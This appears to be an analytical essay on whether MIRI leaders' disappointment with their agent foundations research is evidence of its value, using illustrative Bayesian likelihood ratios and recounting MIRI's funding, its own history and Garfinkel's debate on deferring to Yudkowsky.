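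Resolution also has far more money. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant of US$160 million, enough to cover MIRI's 2025 spending for more than 22 years. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which judged MIRI's agenda unfavourably in 2016. But the grant is for Resolution as a whole, so it does not show that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind about agent foundations.

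### What MIRI supports now

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It did not specify how much of this was theory. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that also included most of its governance work. MIRI counted Soares and Yudkowsky among the roughly seven full-time members of its communications team.

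A former employee who left early in 2026 wrote that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research. The reason the former employee gave for keeping some was that nobody at MIRI wanted to halt AI forever, so people would eventually need a technical solution.

MIRI has not resumed its theoretical research despite raising more money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The total is more than twice what MIRI spent in 2025. The June 2026 newsletter, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), introduced six papers on technical governance and a daily service of AI news and commentary. MIRI's posts that autumn included a memo on Chinese statements about governing AI and an offer of 1,000 free copies of Soares and Yudkowsky's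 book. If MIRI's leaders had thought the theory was promising and lacked only money, 2026 would have been a good year to hire theorists again.

### How MIRI tells its own history

The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "the present understanding of AI", everyone will die. Their judgment covers everything the field, including MIRI, has learned so far, but they do not rule out that better theory could help.

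A reviewer reported in *Book Review* that the authors also concede in the book that their earlier efforts to prevent the catastrophe have often "not gone great". The reviewer's example was that MIRI's warnings about superintelligence had inspired people to found companies to build it. The concession is therefore at least as much about MIRI's influence on others as about its research.

MIRI now writes on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. The website's history of MIRI is less precise than the statements MIRI made at the time. It describes MIRI's leaders as becoming pessimistic in 2020 about its "existing research directions" bearing fruit in time, but the December 2020 announcement was only about the 2017 programme. Someone relying on the website could easily conclude that MIRI gave up on both programmes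 at once. The history also dates the foundational research to 2013 to 2018 and leaves out the team's departure in 2024.

At least one employee distinguished more clearly than the history does between MIRI's agent foundations work and a later research push. In a forum discussion of the 2025 appeal, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They thought the later push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. They gave no measure of success for either.

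## Are the leaders' judgments evidence about the value of agent foundations?

A research programme can be valuable in one way and a failure in another. Four different questions about agent foundations are easy to run together:

1. Did it solve alignment?
2. Did it produce knowledge that will last?
3. Was it a better bet than the alternatives?
4. Is it worth continuing?

MIRI's leaders are highly credible on whether their work solved alignment, because they would have had every reason to announce a solution. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that MIRI had none. But hardly anyone had thought it did, so readers learned little from his statement.

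The leaders' opinion matters much less for judging whether the research produced lasting knowledge. Soares's disappointment doesn't affect the proofs in *Logical Induction*, which anyone with enough mathematics can check. People disagree about how important the results are, but they can read the papers and judge for themselves. If anything, the leaders' view here was mildly favourable, since Bensinger understood them to think that the older research had produced some useful results.

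Whether the theory was a good bet depends on its chances when MIRI made the bet. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two estimates of the theory's chance of helping to avert a catastrophe, Dewey's 10% and a lower one of 2%. The reader then learns that the theory did not help. That outcome was likely on either estimate (90% on Dewey's and 98% on the lower one), so the reader's confidence in Dewey's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

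The leaders' opinion is most relevant to whether the work is worth continuing, because they compared the remaining work with the time left to do it. But they were judging a particular team with the tools it had then. Someone deciding in 2026 whether to fund Resolution's theorists has to account for how much of the research can be automated.

### How far a verdict should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the evidence was equally likely either way, so nobody should change their mind.

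The hypothesis is that agent foundations was valuable, meaning it made good progress on the problems it studied. The evidence is that MIRI's leaders said they were disappointed. This example assumes the reader starts out 50% confident in the hypothesis, or at odds of 1. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often research leaders voice disappointment in good work.

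If only a full solution before AGI would satisfy the leaders, almost any programme would disappoint them. They might express disappointment with probability 0.8 if the theory was valuable and 0.9 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.89, which lowers the reader's credence that the theory was valuable only from 50% to 47%. If the leaders were judging ordinary scientific progress, they would be much less likely to complain about good work. The probabilities might then be 0.3 and 0.9, giving a ratio of one third and lowering the reader's credence from 50% to 25%.

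| Standard the leaders were using | Chance of disappointment if valuable | Chance of disappointment if not | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full solution before AGI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Ordinary scientific progress | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Unknown, but 80% likely to be a full solution | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% |

The difference comes entirely from how the leaders would have reacted to good work. Most of their statements were about whether research would help in time, so the last row is probably closer to the truth than the middle one.

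The statements from 2020 to 2023 are not independent evidence. They came from two close colleagues, or from a third colleague describing their views, and several repeated the same opinion about time. Treating five of them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of one third each, would wrongly reduce the 50% to about 0.4%.

### What the leaders knew, risked and did

MIRI's leaders had seen research that outsiders had not, which matters most for the 2017 programme but also somewhat for the theory. MIRI wrote in December 2020 that most of the research it ran alongside the 2017 programme was also private by default, and that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. People who judge MIRI by its papers may therefore be seeing its better ideas, while the leaders also remembered the ones that went nowhere. That makes the leaders better judges of how fast the work was going, but not of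 whether a published theorem is valuable.

The leaders' judgment also went at least partly against their own interests. People have less reason to invent a claim that is likely to lose them money or damage their reputation. Donors had paid for the research that Soares said had largely failed, and he had publicly championed it.

The immediate financial risk was small, however. MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just awarded it another $563,000. It held no formal fundraiser that winter. But it said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid, and an organisation that cared only about money could have kept promoting the old plans.

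A more serious difficulty is that MIRI had argued for years that alignment is extremely hard. A capable group's failure to solve a problem supports the claim that the problem is hard. MIRI's leaders could therefore concede that their research had failed and still gain support for their main message.

How much this weakens the admission depends on the explanation given with it. Soares conceded that he and his colleagues might have done the work badly, which reflects poorly on him and doesn't support MIRI's message. Yudkowsky's later view, that alignment is too hard for people at their current level of intelligence, was much less embarrassing for MIRI. MIRI's interests had also changed by then. In 2020, good news about the research would have pleased donors. By January 2024, MIRI was calling for an international halt to AI development, and good news about alignment would have made the halt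 seem less necessary. The 2020 statement is therefore more credible as an admission than the later ones.

The leaders' criticism of their own research would be unusually valuable if other people were reluctant to criticise MIRI. In a comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of the September 2021 chat, one reader complained of a taboo on criticising MIRI and Yudkowsky too harshly on a forum for alignment researchers. But the reader later apologised and wrote that the comment failed on many points, and Christiano openly criticised MIRI the following year.

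Finally, the leaders acted on what they said. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped making research their main work, and MIRI eventually parted with its theorists. This is good evidence that they were sincere, but people also act on sincere beliefs that turn out to be false, as Yudkowsky did early in his career.

### Pessimism about everything

MIRI wrote in 2020 that losing hope in its own recent work "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives". Because MIRI was pessimistic about both, its judgments are weak evidence about which approach was better.

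Suppose Yudkowsky would condemn the better of two programmes with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.95, and he condemns both. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.95 whether agent foundations or the other programme is better. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and his judgments are no evidence about which is better.

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky praised Olah and Christiano for attempting work that mattered. These exceptions are more informative than his general pessimism because he could easily have left them out. But he did not rank agent foundations below the work most other people were doing. When MIRI changed course, it moved towards politics rather than someone else's research.

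The leaders' long-standing gloom is also a weaker reason to discount their verdict than it seems, because they were gloomy about humanity while still hopeful about their research. Soares put the chance of sufficient safeguards at 5% in 2014, yet in December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress on the 2017 programme, despite disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares called the programme largely failed. Something prompted that change of mind, even if it was only another year of slow work. There is no similar pair of dated statements about agent foundations, so the change is mainly evidence about the 2017 programme.

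### What Soares's three explanations mean for the theory

Soares left open whether the 2017 programme's disappointing results came from poor implementation, the difficulty of the domain, or a flaw in the underlying theory. How much those results count against agent foundations depends on which it was.

Poor implementation would be little evidence about the value of agent foundations, because mistakes in MIRI's software would not affect a proof by Garrabrant. A difficult domain would probably slow agent foundations too, but that is no reason to prefer another approach unless that approach avoids the difficulty.

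A flaw in the theory would count against agent foundations only if agent foundations shared it. For example, the hope of building AI without gradient descent could be mistaken even if the theory of logical uncertainty is sound.

If the three causes are equally likely, and a flaw in the theory has an even chance of affecting agent foundations too, the chance of a flaw that affects agent foundations is roughly one in six. If such a flaw would reduce the probability that agent foundations is valuable from 50% to 20%, the overall probability is 5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 20%, or 45%. It would be 40% even if every flaw in the theory also affected agent foundations. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but a reader would need much more extreme ones to conclude from the 2017 programme alone that the older theory was worthless.

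MIRI's plans suggest that it did not put all the blame on the theory either. One of the three possible strategies it listed in December 2020 was to carry forward theories and insights from the 2017 work "in a different form".

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, meaning adopt his beliefs because he holds them, without assessing the arguments for them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

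Garfinkel wrote most of the post after "Death with Dignity", which he thought had frightened people more than its arguments justified. He considered Yudkowsky's record in forecasting technology mixed at best, and thought Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic and overconfident claims. Garfinkel took the danger from AI seriously, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him.

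He gave six examples. Most of the replies in the table come from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and went through the examples one by one.

| Example | Garfinkel's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, 1999 | Yudkowsky expected it by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | He was about 20 and has since disowned his early views |
| AGI from his own team, 2001 | He expected it "probably around 2008 or 2010" | He called the date only a guess |
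| Debate with the economist Robin Hanson, 2008 | He expected a small team with little computing power to build an AI that would soon take over the world | Progress may still turn out to be sudden and local |
| Early arguments for danger from AI | He treated them as nearly decisive despite large gaps | They were strong enough to establish the basic risk |
| Coherence arguments, 2010s | He overestimated what they imply about real AI | Critics misunderstood how he used them |
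| His own record | He has not taken his mistakes into account | He has disowned the early ones and still believes the rest |

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post.

The nanotechnology example caused the sharpest disagreement. Habryka compared citing it to digging up someone's school essays, and recalled believing in high school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky had come to believe a new technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, had helped to found an institute partly for that reason, and had spent years on the problem, so this was more than a careless opinion. Garfinkel thought it closely resembled Yudkowsky's present belief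 about AI.

Bensinger drew the opposite lesson from the comparison. He thought worse of a student who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it than of one who acts on it. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's seriousness. But the nanotechnology did not arrive, so the episode also shows that his willingness to act on a belief is weak evidence that it is true. For the same reason, the decision to step back from research is weak evidence for the pessimism behind it.

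Habryka first cited Christiano as having said that Hanson's predictions in the 2008 debate looked especially bad. Christiano corrected him in the comments, saying that he had criticised Hanson's dates for AGI but thought the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on whether progress would be continuous and spread across many groups. Habryka then edited his comment. Four more years of progress have not made it more plausible that a small team in a basement would build AGI.

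Coherence arguments are the example closest to agent foundations. They try to show that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. Shah had objected that this implies little about how future AI systems will behave. If he is right, some of MIRI's theory may describe agents that nobody will build, which is a reason to doubt its relevance whatever MIRI's leaders think of it. However, Habryka and Shah both pointed out a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's meaning, and Garfinkel wrote after the discussion that he might remove the example.

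Garfinkel also conceded there that he had not properly supported his main claim. The post did little to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience and originality, which are reasons to defer to him. Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Future Matters, a newsletter on the long-term future, broadly agreed with Garfinkel and suspected that a more systematic review would support him, but it found some of the objections to his method plausible. Six selected examples can show that a person is capable of serious overconfidence, but they can't show how often he is overconfident.

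### Good ideas and good estimates

Ngo rejected Garfinkel's conclusion more fundamentally. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called him one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that people who have never made a large claim have no large mistakes on their record, and that anyone who makes such claims in a new field will have "a mixed track record". He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities mattered much less.

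The writer Gwern similarly argued that the growth of AI safety research, which he credited largely to Yudkowsky, should count in Yudkowsky's favour. Garfinkel replied with the analogy of somebody who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Other people would have raised their own much lower estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but this would not show that 50% had been reasonable. He later added that a pioneer may be early because of overconfidence, and may be attached to the theory.

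Both positions give a reader some reason not to rely heavily on the leaders' verdict about agent foundations. Garfinkel distrusts Yudkowsky's estimates. Ngo values Yudkowsky's ideas more than his estimates. Agent foundations is one of those ideas, while the later statement that it will not produce enough in time is an estimate. Ngo would still want to know which way Yudkowsky's view had changed, but someone who accepts Ngo's argument should take the original case for agent foundations at least as seriously as the later disappointment.

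Shah objected that people who have to make decisions need the numbers. If there were a 99.99% chance that AI would kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic would matter in only one possible future out of 10,000. Shah put the chance of doom below 50%, so by his estimate it would matter in more than half of possible futures. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was closer to 95%, in which case it would still matter in only one out of 20.

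Ngo answered with the example of a hypothetical organisation that would help Yudkowsky do more research. In the example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his agenda and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo halved the 90% to allow for overconfidence and gave the result 30% of the weight: 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205. That is only about twice his own 10%, a difference he thought would seldom change a grant decision. Shah thought something had gone wrong with the method, since it seemed to imply that no project could be more than about ten times as good as another that its critics also liked.

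Shah is right that a probability of being correct is not the same as the value of a project, but averaging probabilities can still show how much a pessimist's opinion should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader agrees with Dewey that the theory has a 10% chance of helping, and MIRI's leaders would say 1%. If the reader gives the leaders' estimate 30% of the weight, the result is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.3%. Even if the leaders said zero, it would be 7%. To arrive at a much lower estimate, the reader would have to give the leaders' opinion most of the weight.

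Ngo eventually suggested comparing policies instead of probabilities. A person would give each coherent worldview a share of influence, to be used on the decisions that matter most under that worldview. MIRI's leaders now care most about halting AI development, so they would presumably use their influence on that and leave the funding of a few theorists to people who care more about it.

### Does Soares count separately?

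Garfinkel's examples are all Yudkowsky's, but Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed. One commenter thought the discussion had overlooked Soares, who had come to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky, seemed no less capable, and had reached similar estimates of doom. Another replied that this was not much independent evidence, because MIRI was unlikely to have chosen a director who disagreed. The first commenter answered that Soares's insight and years of research counted regardless of his job.

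If two people independently judge the theory by the standard of ordinary scientific progress, and each verdict has a likelihood ratio of one third, the reader's probability falls from 50% to 10%. If one person follows the other, it falls only to 25%. Soares and Yudkowsky worked on the same projects, discussed them for years and shared most of their assumptions about AGI, so the right figure is probably closer to 25%. On the stricter standard of a full solution before AGI, even two independent verdicts would lower the probability only from 50% to about 44%.

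### Trusting one verdict and not the other

Readers who think the leaders' forecasts of doom are badly overconfident need a reason to trust the leaders' judgment of their own research before citing their disappointment as proof that the theory was worthless.

One possible reason is that the leaders knew their own research firsthand. Christiano complained in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, while being mostly ignorant of the field's current state. Yudkowsky did know MIRI's research well, so it is consistent to believe him that it has stalled and still doubt his prediction that everyone else's research will stall too.

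Garfinkel's examples give another reason, though he did not draw this conclusion from them. In several, Yudkowsky or his institute overrated their own work. In 2001 the institute was developing a programming language called Flare for building AI, and wrote in its documentation that "Flare is really good". Gwern, who followed the project at the time, thought its premise was ludicrous and said hardly anyone put any effort into it. In 2005 Yudkowsky thought a theory he was developing might let a very small team of brilliant people build AGI. Garfinkel knew of nothing significant built on this line of work, although Gwern argued that the safety problems it raised were real and remain unsolved.

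If someone usually overrates his own work, his low rating of it is strong evidence that it had little value. He might voice disappointment with probability 0.1 if the work was valuable and 0.6 if it was not, so a reader who had thought it 50% likely to be valuable would lower that estimate to 14%. But the same examples also fit a person who is drawn to extreme conclusions and might swing from great confidence in his work to despair about it. If the probabilities for that person are 0.7 and 0.9, the reader's estimate falls only to 44%. Yudkowsky's record doesn't show which description is right. Soares's 2020 statement was at least not extreme, since he defined what he meant by failure and admitted that he did not know the cause.

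Neither reason supports the part of the verdict that depends on the leaders' forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A reader who rejects those forecasts can accept the leaders' report of how fast the work was going and still deny that it was too slow. Accepting the forecasts is a good reason to agree that the theory was late, but not a reason to think it was mistaken.

Bensinger argued in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that the quality of a person's reasoning should count at least as much as their record, because no one can test the important claims about AGI with simple experiments. One commenter warned that readers may study the arguments on both sides and still defer to Yudkowsky on how to weigh them. That danger is smaller with agent foundations than with forecasts of doom, because much of the research is public and readers can ask whether each result is correct, whether anyone has used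 it, and whether it applies to the AI that companies are building.
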